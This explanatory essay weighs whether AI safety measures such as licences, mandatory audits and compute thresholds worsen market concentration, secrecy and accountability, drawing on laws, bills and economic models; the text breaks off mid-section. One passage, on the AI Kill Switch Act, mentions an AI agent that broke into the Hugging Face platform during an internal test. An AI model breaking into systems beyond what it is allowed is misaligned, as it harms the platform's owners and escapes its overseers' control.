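# Do AI safety measures make existing AI problems worse? The critics' claims and the evidence for each

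## What the critics claim and how the claim can be tested

An AI safety measure is a law, company policy or technique whose stated purpose is to prevent harm from AI systems. Some critics argue that such measures do little good. Others go further and argue that they worsen problems AI already causes. Licensing, for example, could further concentrate an already concentrated AI market. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a new agency that would issue licences to develop advanced AI. A licence takes money and staff to obtain, and a company with billions of dollars can spare both more easily than a start-up or a university laboratory can. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a licensing scheme could therefore hold back useful safety research and leave market power with a handful of rich companies.

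The existing problems that critics have in mind include concentrated market power, secrecy about how companies build and test their systems, and weak defences against hackers. They also include discrimination, as when hiring software rejects people for reasons tied to race or sex, and weak accountability, meaning that victims often cannot find out who is responsible for a harmful decision or make them answer for it.

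Most of the disputes concern large language models, programs that learn to write text and computer code by training on enormous quantities of both. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, which store what the model has learned. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model by sending requests. *Safety training* is further training that teaches a model to avoid or refuse harmful output, such as instructions for making a weapon. Anyone who has the weights can undo much of this safety training by training the model again, which is one reason open weights worry people who fear misuse.

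### Who the critics are

AI ethics and accountability researchers study the harm done by systems already in use, and many of them distrust the word "safety" itself. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, asks what happens to a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that track her race or gender. The software works as its makers intended and no hacker has interfered with it. Since nobody has to explain the decision, she has no proof to complain with. Such a system could pass as safe, he argues, and the label would lend it a "veneer of safety". AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* adds a complaint about who runs the safety effort. Companies such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Scale AI helped to set testing standards at the British and American government safety institutes, and in AI Now's view this tied the governments more closely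 to the industry they were supposed to oversee. (AI Now also holds that talk of human extinction has drawn attention away from present harms.)

Competition scholars and anti-monopoly writers worry about safety rules that weaken competition. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) explains that competition pushes established firms to keep improving and lets start-ups bring in new products, and a rule that weakens it would reduce these benefits. The worry became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading companies slow their development together. Such an agreement may break antitrust law, which forbids rivals to collude. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", but it also proposes a way to structure safety talks.

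Open-source developers fear that only a few private companies will be able to reach the frontier of AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) writes, "Safety is not secrecy." He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He wants a well-funded research commons that would let outside scientists do the same for the most advanced AI.

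Free-market politicians and investors fear that safety rules will protect large firms from smaller rivals. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", told Amodei to stop pretending that "antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reprints this reply and his warning that the companies' own regulatory framework would be a bid for regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

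The last group of critics takes the danger of human extinction from AI seriously but expects particular rules to backfire. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a forum post, makes the case through short stories about an invented American regulator. In one, a researcher wants to keep investigating what a new model might be capable of, but her manager orders her to work only on a minor fault in face recognition, because the regulator will not approve the model until she fixes it. In another, a law forbids anyone without a licence to train models above a certain size, the useful open models disappear, and the largest companies' profits double. The writer does not expect all of this to happen and calls the stories archetypes rather than predictions.

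The critics are not a movement, and they often want opposite things. Sacks wants the companies' safety framework kept out of law. The AI Now Institute wants more law, and faults the industry for fighting SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review duties on the largest developers. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The institute's *A Roadmap for Action* campaigns against the industry's unchecked power. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it. So if a rule were shown to have strengthened the biggest firms, one critic would ask for its repeal and another for a tougher version aimed at those firms.

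### Why the goals of regulation conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from conflicts between goals. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law-review article by lawyers and computer scientists, examines four common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It distinguishes two ways a proposal can go wrong. Under *regulatory mismatch*, the rule does not fit the harm it is aimed at. Under *value conflict*, the rule may work well but still set back another goal the public cares about.

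Their example of a value conflict is privacy against fairness. To find out whether a system treats racial groups differently, an investigator needs to know people's race, but good privacy practice is to collect as little personal data as possible. American agencies met this problem when a presidential order required them to assess racial disparities in their work while the Privacy Act of 1974 limited the data they could hold. Twenty-one of 25 agencies said data difficulties impeded the assessments, though the privacy law did not necessarily cause all of those difficulties. Open-weight models raise a similar conflict. Fear of a future catastrophe may be a reason to restrict them, but researchers can find and reduce bias more easily in a model they can inspect.

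Mismatch can be just as much of a problem. American employment guidance treats selecting a protected group at less than 80 per cent of the majority group's rate as a warning sign. Software companies often meet this test by deleting any information that correlates strongly with race or sex. Guha and colleagues point out that the deleted information may be the best predictor of job performance, in which case the software passes the test but judges applicants less accurately.

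Efforts to protect safety and efforts to protect competition can also undermine each other. Hanley and Rao worry about what companies might do under an antitrust exemption. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that without some accommodation, fear of antitrust scrutiny may keep laboratories from testing models jointly or sharing information about dangers, even where this would plainly help. Both can be right. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide to AI legislation, accordingly includes the effect on concentration of power among seven factors for lawmakers to weigh when they design a measure.

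If goals conflict this often, almost any measure that has an effect will set back another goal. Guha and colleagues go further and conclude that some proposals may worsen the problems they were meant to solve. They still see a role for government, and recommend that regulators collect reports of harmful incidents and oversee independent audits.

### Three questions to put to every measure

The claim that safety measures make things worse can have several meanings, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. It helps to ask three questions separately.

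The claim that a safety measure makes a problem worse can be tested with three questions. The first is whether the measure caused the harm, which requires only evidence of a harm and of a link between it and the measure. The second is whether the problem is worse than it would have been without the measure. Answering this also requires accounting for any relief the measure brings to the same problem and for trends that were already under way. The third is whether the measure causes more harm than it prevents. This involves weighing one kind of harm against another, so people who agree on every fact may still answer it differently.

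A hypothetical case shows how the questions can have different answers. Ten companies sell chatbots that give medical advice. The government introduces a compulsory safety test, and two small companies close, both blaming its cost. One had run out of money and would have closed anyway. The other would have survived, so the test drove a company out of the market and the answer to the first question is yes. Eight sellers remain instead of nine, so the answer to the second is also yes. Customers pay $2 million a year more as a result. But the test also uncovered a chatbot that recommended dangerous doses of a common drug, and correcting it saves patients $40 million a year in injuries and hospital care, so the answer to the third question is no.

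The second answer also changes if hospitals trust the test and start buying from a newcomer that has passed it. The market then has nine sellers again. The test still put one company out of business, but the market is no more concentrated than it would have been without the test.

The third question is hard to answer for AI because the harm prevented is often an event that has not happened. The answer depends on the *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. After researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots could point students without scientific training towards viruses capable of starting a pandemic, Guha and colleagues did a small check of marginal risk by browsing Wikipedia, where they found substantially similar pointers. Restricting chatbots would prevent little if such pointers were all they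 added. But the check covered only written hints from chatbots of 2023, so it is weak evidence about far more capable models that can guide a person through practical work.

The baseline needs the same care, because some rules usually exist already. A measure that improves on doing nothing may also be worse than an alternative that costs less. For example, making biological weapons is already illegal, and Guha and colleagues suggest that inspecting laboratories that synthesise genetic material more closely might do more against them than rules on language models would.

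### What counts as evidence

The best evidence comes from directly observing the measure, or a close variant, applied to AI. For example, a researcher might count the companies in a market before and after an audit rule takes effect, or compare how often a model refuses the same harmless questions with and without safety training.

Where nobody has such observations, writers draw analogies to other industries. The worth of an analogy depends on whether the causes of the result in the other industry are also present in AI. Guha and colleagues recall the alarm about synthetic biology in 2010, when commentators feared that amateurs would build deadly organisms at home. A later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. The parallel is a fair warning against panic, but it is weaker than it looks, because the amateurs' lack of skill kept the danger small, and a model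 that could coach them would remove that protection. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* asks readers to imagine established drug companies designing an approval process so costly that cheap generic drugs never reach the market. Because the case is imaginary, it illustrates the fear of regulatory capture but adds no evidence for it.

Theoretical support is an argument or a formal model showing that a harm can occur under stated assumptions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) is a good example. In its model, a "generalist" company develops a general-purpose AI system, a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. If the government sets a minimum safety level for the specialist alone, the generalist may stop spending on safety because it knows the specialist must reach the minimum anyway.

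In the simplest version of their model, the generalist brings the product to safety level *b* and the specialist raises it to a final level *s*. Revenue is 4*s*, shared equally, and the costs are *b*² for the generalist and (*s* − *b*)² for the specialist. (The numbers and the fixed equal split are illustrative.) With no rule, each company adds safety until a further unit would cost more than the 2 it brings in. Each therefore adds 1, so final safety is 2 and the generalist's profit is 4 − 1 = 3. Suppose a rule now requires the specialist to reach at least 1.6. If the generalist adds nothing, the specialist has to do all the work but stays in business, because it still makes a small profit of 3.2 − 2.56 = 0.64. The generalist's profit is then 3.2 instead of 3, so it adds nothing, and final safety falls from 2 to 1.6. With these numbers, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 has this effect, while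 a lower one changes nothing.

Laufer and colleagues find the effect in a wide range of settings, as long as the generalist would have spent something on safety without the rule and the specialist still gains from taking part. They also find that, compared with no regulation, suitable minimums for both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off. Their model is therefore an argument against weak rules that apply only to the specialist, but a poor argument against safety rules in general. We need direct evidence to tell whether real AI companies cut their safety spending in this way.

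Many participants argue from motive instead of applying these tests. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Anthropic would gain from a slowdown. That may be true, but a rule can benefit a company and still protect the public, as a law requiring smoke alarms does. The critics have interests too. A company that gives away model weights stands to gain if governments leave open models alone. Companies' interests also change. AI Now observes that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. If his motives determined whether regulation was a good idea, the answer would have changed in that time. A commercial stake is a good reason to distrust claims that only the company can check, such as the results of unpublished tests, and to read the details of its proposals closely, but judging a rule's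 effect on the market or public safety still requires examining the rule.

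## Licences and mandatory audits for frontier developers

A company that needs a licence may not build a frontier model until a regulator gives permission, which the regulator can later withdraw. An approval requirement applies to the product instead. The company may do research freely, but before selling each new model it must convince the regulator that the model is safe enough, as a drug maker does with a new medicine. Under an audit duty, the company can release models without permission, but an outside examiner periodically checks its work and writes a report.

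People who argue about "licensing AI" often mean all three, which confuses the argument about market power. A regulator who can refuse a licence decides who competes, while an auditor who finds a fault can embarrass a company and perhaps expose it to a fine, but can't remove it from the market. The frontier rules that got furthest in the United States in 2026 were mostly audit rules.

### From Altman's proposal to the laws of 2026

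In May 2023, Altman proposed to the Senate an agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that ignored safety standards. He added that he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. Congress never created the agency.

The closest current proposal to a licence for frontier developers comes from the left of the Democratic Party. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan under which AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Jayapal intends the charter to break up concentrated power, so a company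 could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. The plan is still a framework that has not been introduced as a bill, and it does not define "AI company".

A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer to requiring approval. Developers that use more than a set amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) would have to submit their models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

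California began by regulating AI auditors through AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. A companion law, SB 813, sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. The registry does not itself require any audits. An early version of AB 1405 set minimum standards for audits under any state statute, according to a summary by the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, so a different statute has to create the duty to undergo one.

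Illinois has adopted an audit requirement for large AI developers in its market. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require third-party audits of such companies. The Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as a company that has trained one and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins only on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

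The most detailed scheme is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, a federal bill that is not yet law. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model; a report of any critical safety incident within 72 hours |
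| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration and a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

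The yearly audit checks whether the company kept to its own published framework. A company that promised to run four tests before each release would pass if it ran all four, even if it should have run ten. The Commerce Department would limit how little a company can promise by setting minimum requirements for the frameworks. The verifier, by contrast, has to judge whether the framework itself is good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

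So the bill licenses the verifiers and leaves the developers unlicensed. It does forbid a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration, which looks like a licence, but the company registers by paying a fee and filing a form that lists its names, offices, owners and contacts. No official has to find its models safe first. The real power to stop a company lies elsewhere. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. (The government had already ordered one model offline, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026.)

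Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had not received a vote by early September. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not published the full text of her version by the end of November. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the new session opens in January 2027, and the incoming Democratic majority would then have to start again.

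### What compliance costs a small firm

Licences and mandatory audits could protect the largest firms in two ways. Compliance may cost more than small firms can afford, or large firms may shape the rules to suit themselves. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a rule can ruin small firms even if nobody lobbied for it, and a rule shaped by large firms may cost small firms nothing, for instance if its purpose is to cancel stricter laws.

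If compliance cost every firm $5 million a year (an invented figure) for auditors, lawyers and engineers to document the tests, a firm with $10 million in revenue would spend half of it on compliance, while a firm with $10 billion would spend 0.05 per cent. Few small firms could afford that, and some would never start because investors would foresee the cost.

The Illinois audit duty exempts firms with revenue below $500 million, so a firm with revenue of $10 million would pay nothing. If an audit costs $5 million, the burden is greatest for a firm just above the threshold, at 1 per cent of revenue. The threshold still creates a smaller problem, because a firm with revenue of $498 million that accepted a $4 million contract would then owe $5 million for an audit and lose money overall. That might delay the firm's growth, but it would hardly keep the firm out of the market.

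Revenue is a poor measure of the burden that the federal tiers would place on AI laboratories, many of which spend far more than they earn. A firm with the minimum revenue of $50 million over three years earns about $17 million a year, and $5 million a year in compliance costs would be 30 per cent of that. But to reach this tier, the firm must also have spent $1 billion on AI in the same three years. Compliance would add at most 1.5 per cent to that spending, or $15 million, which a company that can raise $1 billion from investors could also raise.

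The Illinois and federal tests would also cover different companies. A laboratory with $20 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would face only the federal audit. An oil company that trained a single frontier model for $300 million would face only the Illinois one.

Exemptions can weaken a rule's protection. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July 2026, would require operators to keep the ability to shut their systems down, but only for systems that they offer to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the Hugging Face platform. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have applied to it. The FRONTIER Act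 avoids this gap because its threshold is based on the company's size rather than the product's earnings, and because it covers internal use. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), wants audits for all frontier developers, which would close more gaps but bring back some of the burden on smaller developers.

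The $5 million figure can't yet be checked against the actual cost of an Illinois audit, since the duty starts in 2028. The best-known official estimate is for a different rule, which covers high-risk uses of AI such as hiring software. In a study for the European Commission's assessment of its proposed AI Act, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company with no quality-management system would pay roughly €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The upper set-up figure is a third of a year's revenue for a firm that takes in €1 million, which is a serious barrier, but it is trivial for a firm that can train a frontier model.

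The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, gives a far larger figure, estimating that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which the group expects because it assumes that companies would adopt AI faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate is a forecast of economic growth and does not measure what an audit costs. The concern about fifty conflicting sets of state rules also applies less to frontier developers than to most AI companies. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine describe the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as substantially harmonised, so a developer that already complies with two of them has little new to do for the third beyond the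 audit. The laws differ in details such as the deadline for reporting a serious incident, which is 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but a company can meet all three deadlines by observing the shortest.

### What happened under privacy law and drug approval

Economists have measured the effects of costly rules on small firms in other industries. The most cited cases come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that regulators began to enforce in May 2018.

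In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites' use of these vendors for European visitors had fallen by 15 per cent. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative share. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, though it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

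This is good evidence that a rule meant to protect the public can strengthen dominant firms, but fixed costs may not have been the cause. Website owners who worry about being fined for a vendor's mistakes have reason to keep the vendor they trust most, which is often the largest. The same could happen in AI if hospitals and banks decided that only famous laboratories were safe to buy from. Audits could add to this advantage if only the largest firms undergo them. But if a small laboratory can volunteer for an audit, a good report would give cautious customers a reason to try it.

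Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a much larger effect. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, and they estimate that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the rate at which new apps arrived. In their economic model, which compares the long run with and without the law, the benefit to consumers from apps fell by about a third. Most of the concern is about the apps that were never made. Successful apps are hard to predict, so when half as many new apps appear, some of the missing ones would have been hits.

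A developer with little money and a half-finished app may well give up when faced with a legal duty. A company that has spent a billion dollars on training is less likely to, and the federal and Illinois audit rules apply only to companies of roughly that size. The app study is much more relevant to a rule without exemptions, such as Jayapal's charter, which even a small company would need. The charter's supporters would have to explain why it would not lead to fewer new AI companies, as the GDPR led to fewer new apps. They might answer that breaking up the largest companies would make room for newcomers, but those newcomers would still have to afford the charter.

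Drug approval is the usual model for an AI licence. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether the system run by the US Food and Drug Administration would suit frontier models. The paper is conceptual and has no data on prices or market shares. They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government decision that depends on the results, and they give several reasons why simply copying the FDA's system would work badly for AI.

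An AI model is harder to define than a drug, which is a fixed compound given in a known dose for a named disease. Developers update their models, customers retrain them or connect them to other software, and each change may alter what a model can do. Drug trials also measure known outcomes in a sample of patients, whereas nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might cause harm or estimate the probability of each. Some of those harms could spread well beyond the model's user. Many parties also share responsibility for an AI product, from the laboratory that trains the model to the business that deploys it. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that regulators should learn from lighter rules and better testing before attempting to require approval.

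Carpenter and Ezell's argument is mostly about whether approval would work, and only indirectly about who would profit. If a regulator doesn't know what to test for, it may ask for more and more documents, which large firms can produce more easily. But drug approval let patients trust drugs from companies they had never heard of. An AI regulator could do the same for unknown laboratories only if its tests separated safe models from dangerous ones, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that current tests can.

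### Whether the large firms shape the rules

Evidence of capture has to show who influenced a rule and in which direction. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies decide which questions policymakers discuss. Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten named influence over academics and nine named control of information. Such interviews record informed opinion and cannot measure how much a company changed a law.

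The experts mainly feared that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. This fits poorly with the usual view among critics of licensing, who expect large firms to lobby for heavy rules that keep rivals out.

The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 better fits the critics' fear that large developers want safety law to keep out competitors. The bill was lenient towards small firms, since it applied to new models only if they cost more than $100 million to train. Large developers hoping to hold back start-ups would have had little reason to support it, because its duties fell mostly on themselves. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups. Anthropic first asked for changes and then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits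 probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it.

Large firms may have opposed SB 1047 because it exempted small firms, and so would have imposed costs on large ones without keeping rivals out. The response to the bill therefore shows that large firms do not welcome safety rules in general and that the market leaders do not act as a bloc, but not that large firms would reject a licence that did keep rivals out.

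In 2024, OpenAI argued that Washington, not California, should regulate frontier AI. In March 2025, it asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. By September 2026, it was calling for mandatory national rules instead, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Public alarm after the summer's security incidents may explain the change as well as a plan to exclude competitors would. OpenAI has preferred a single national rulebook throughout.

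That preference points to the more plausible form of capture, in which companies accept a mild federal law because it removes stricter state ones. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project made this charge against the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed. She told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Some people who take catastrophic risk seriously agreed. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override state law.

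Bullock's verdict depends on what the draft is compared with. Its audit and reporting duties would improve on having no law, but several states already had laws, and the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that this ban would have reached beyond catastrophic risk. It would have affected a California statute that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, so in that respect a law passed for safety would have increased secrecy.

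The bill's later history is evidence against complete capture, though. Industry groups had pressed for an override of state law for more than a year, but Trahan's November version would keep any state law that protects the public better than the federal bill does. If that version passes, Illinois could still add to its audit rules. The override that critics called a gift to the large companies may have been a bargaining position that its Democratic sponsor gave up once her party won the midterm elections.

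The auditors could also be captured. The idea of licensed private verifiers comes partly from an April 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the version in the FRONTIER Act, arguing that competition will reward verifiers who are fast, competent and cheap, and that the threat of losing their licence will keep them rigorous.

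A developer that chooses its own verifier may also prefer a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds and could choose whichever agency gave the better rating. The FRONTIER Act appears to be written with this kind of problem in mind. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it loses its licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. For the yearly compliance audit, the auditor and the developer may not own stakes in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These protections are sensible, but the very large tier would contain only a handful of companies, and a verifier that gets most of its income from one customer will find it hard to displease that customer.

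The audits should also help with critics' complaint that companies decide for themselves what to tell the public about their safety work. Under the bill, a large developer would have to publish a summary of each audit and the report itself within 30 days. It could redact trade secrets and security details, but it would have to explain why and send the government an unredacted copy. Even a heavily redacted outside audit would be more than most companies publish now.

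### Why the choice of target matters

A rule's drawbacks also depend on where in the production chain it applies. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak minimum safety standard for the specialist alone lowered the safety of the final product. That finding is more relevant here than the model's headline result.

A regulator first announces a minimum for the generalist, the specialist or both. The two companies then bargain over how to divide the revenue before either starts work. If either walks away, both earn nothing. In the full version, they also choose how well the product performs.

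The invented numbers from the earlier simple version are enough to compare the options. Revenue is four times the final safety level, and the split is equal.

| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist: 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Specialist: 3 | 3 | about 5.7 | about 0 |
| Generalist: 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
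| Generalist: 1.5, specialist: 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

A strict rule for the specialist alone avoids the fall in safety that a weak one causes, but the generalist then contributes just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes almost all the profit. Laufer and colleagues find this result in many settings. In practice, the specialist is often a small company that builds on a large company's model, so a rule aimed only at the companies that use AI can enrich the companies that make it. For the dispute about market power, this may matter more than the fall in safety.

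With minimums for both, safety rises to 3 and each company earns more than it would with no rule. The companies don't reach this level voluntarily because each pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the resulting revenue. An extra unit brings in 4, but the company that pays for it gets 2, so both stop early. They would gain if both went further, but without the rule neither can count on the other to do it.

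Laufer and colleagues also simulated one generalist supplying three specialists, in a model that includes performance as well as safety. Setting a minimum safety level of 1.2 for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields and in total. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the generalist prevented these declines and made the least safe product safer.

The equal split in the table is a simplification, and a specialist who could bargain for a larger share would suffer less. The model also rests on the optimistic assumption that a regulator can measure and enforce safety. Most duties in the Illinois and federal rules concern disclosure and process, and only the federal verifier's judgement resembles a minimum safety level. Still, both sets of rules bind the developers of general-purpose models, so they are not the kind that backfires in the model. Overriding state rules for developers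 without imposing federal duties in their place would be the arrangement to avoid, because state rules on the use of AI would survive and the whole burden would then fall on the companies downstream.

### Can a licence be unenforceable and stifling at once?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case against a true licence in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, which they wrote in 2023, soon after Altman's proposal. They argue that governments could not enforce a licence and that it would concentrate the market.

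Critics of licensing point out that malicious developers would not apply for a licence, so the government would have to watch the data centres where training takes place. That gets harder as training gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to a given level of performance took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012. Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, was trained on 384 processors in 60 days, at a cost the critics put below $1 million. Once so many people can afford to train a model, nobody can police them all. The critics concede that licensing only the most powerful models might be more practical, but say it would delay the problem by a few years at most.

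Under licensing, only a handful of companies could legally build the best models, and Narayanan and Kapoor connect this to other existing problems. If thousands of apps run on one model, a single security flaw in it exposes all of them. If most employers screen applicants with the same model, a person it wrongly rejects is rejected by all of them. The same few companies would also decide what chatbots may say to most users. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have academics, companies and non-profit groups build and test advanced models in parallel.

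An obvious reply is that a rule cannot be both unenforceable and stifling, because a licence that developers can ignore will not stop anyone from competing.

The reply fails when developers face different pressures to comply. If a licence cost $5 million a year, large companies would pay it. A start-up with an office, investors and named directors could neither afford the fee nor risk breaking the law, so it would close. A criminal group could rent computers abroad under a false name and train its model anyway. The public would lose a competitor, and the dangerous model would still exist. Gun and tax laws have the same problem, because they constrain people with something to lose more than people who are already breaking the law.

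The reply still has some merit. Licensing gives the large companies market power only if customers can't download a good unlicensed model and build a business on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's two claims can both be true only if respectable customers avoid unlicensed models while malicious users do not. That's plausible for banks and hospitals, whose lawyers would insist on it, but much less plausible for students, hobbyists and small firms.

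The strength of the two claims also varies over time. Today's most capable models need enormous data centres and billions of dollars, so few companies can build them and a government can find those that do. A licence for these models alone would be fairly easy to enforce, and it would keep out few companies that could otherwise afford to compete. But if training costs kept falling as they did for image classifiers, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. A licence requirement fixed at today's capabilities would by then apply to thousands of small developers. Honest developers would bear the cost of complying, and the government could no longer find the rest. To avoid this, a licensing law has to raise its threshold as costs fall, but it then stops controlling the older capabilities just when they become widely available.

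Both objections apply less to the audit laws. A company cannot easily hide $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in AI spending from a government that already taxes it, and a company below those levels has no audit to pay for. The FRONTIER Act also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds, though not lower them. However, laws with such thresholds do not cover a small group that trains a dangerous model cheaply and in secret.

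## Legal thresholds based on training compute

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Lawmakers would rather regulate models by what they can do, but nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because it has to buy or rent the chips. If it rents them, the cloud company knows too, so a regulator can check. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable, and because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts most small developers.

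### How to work out a model's compute

The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (also called weights), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

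Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta released Llama 3 models of roughly these two sizes in 2024.

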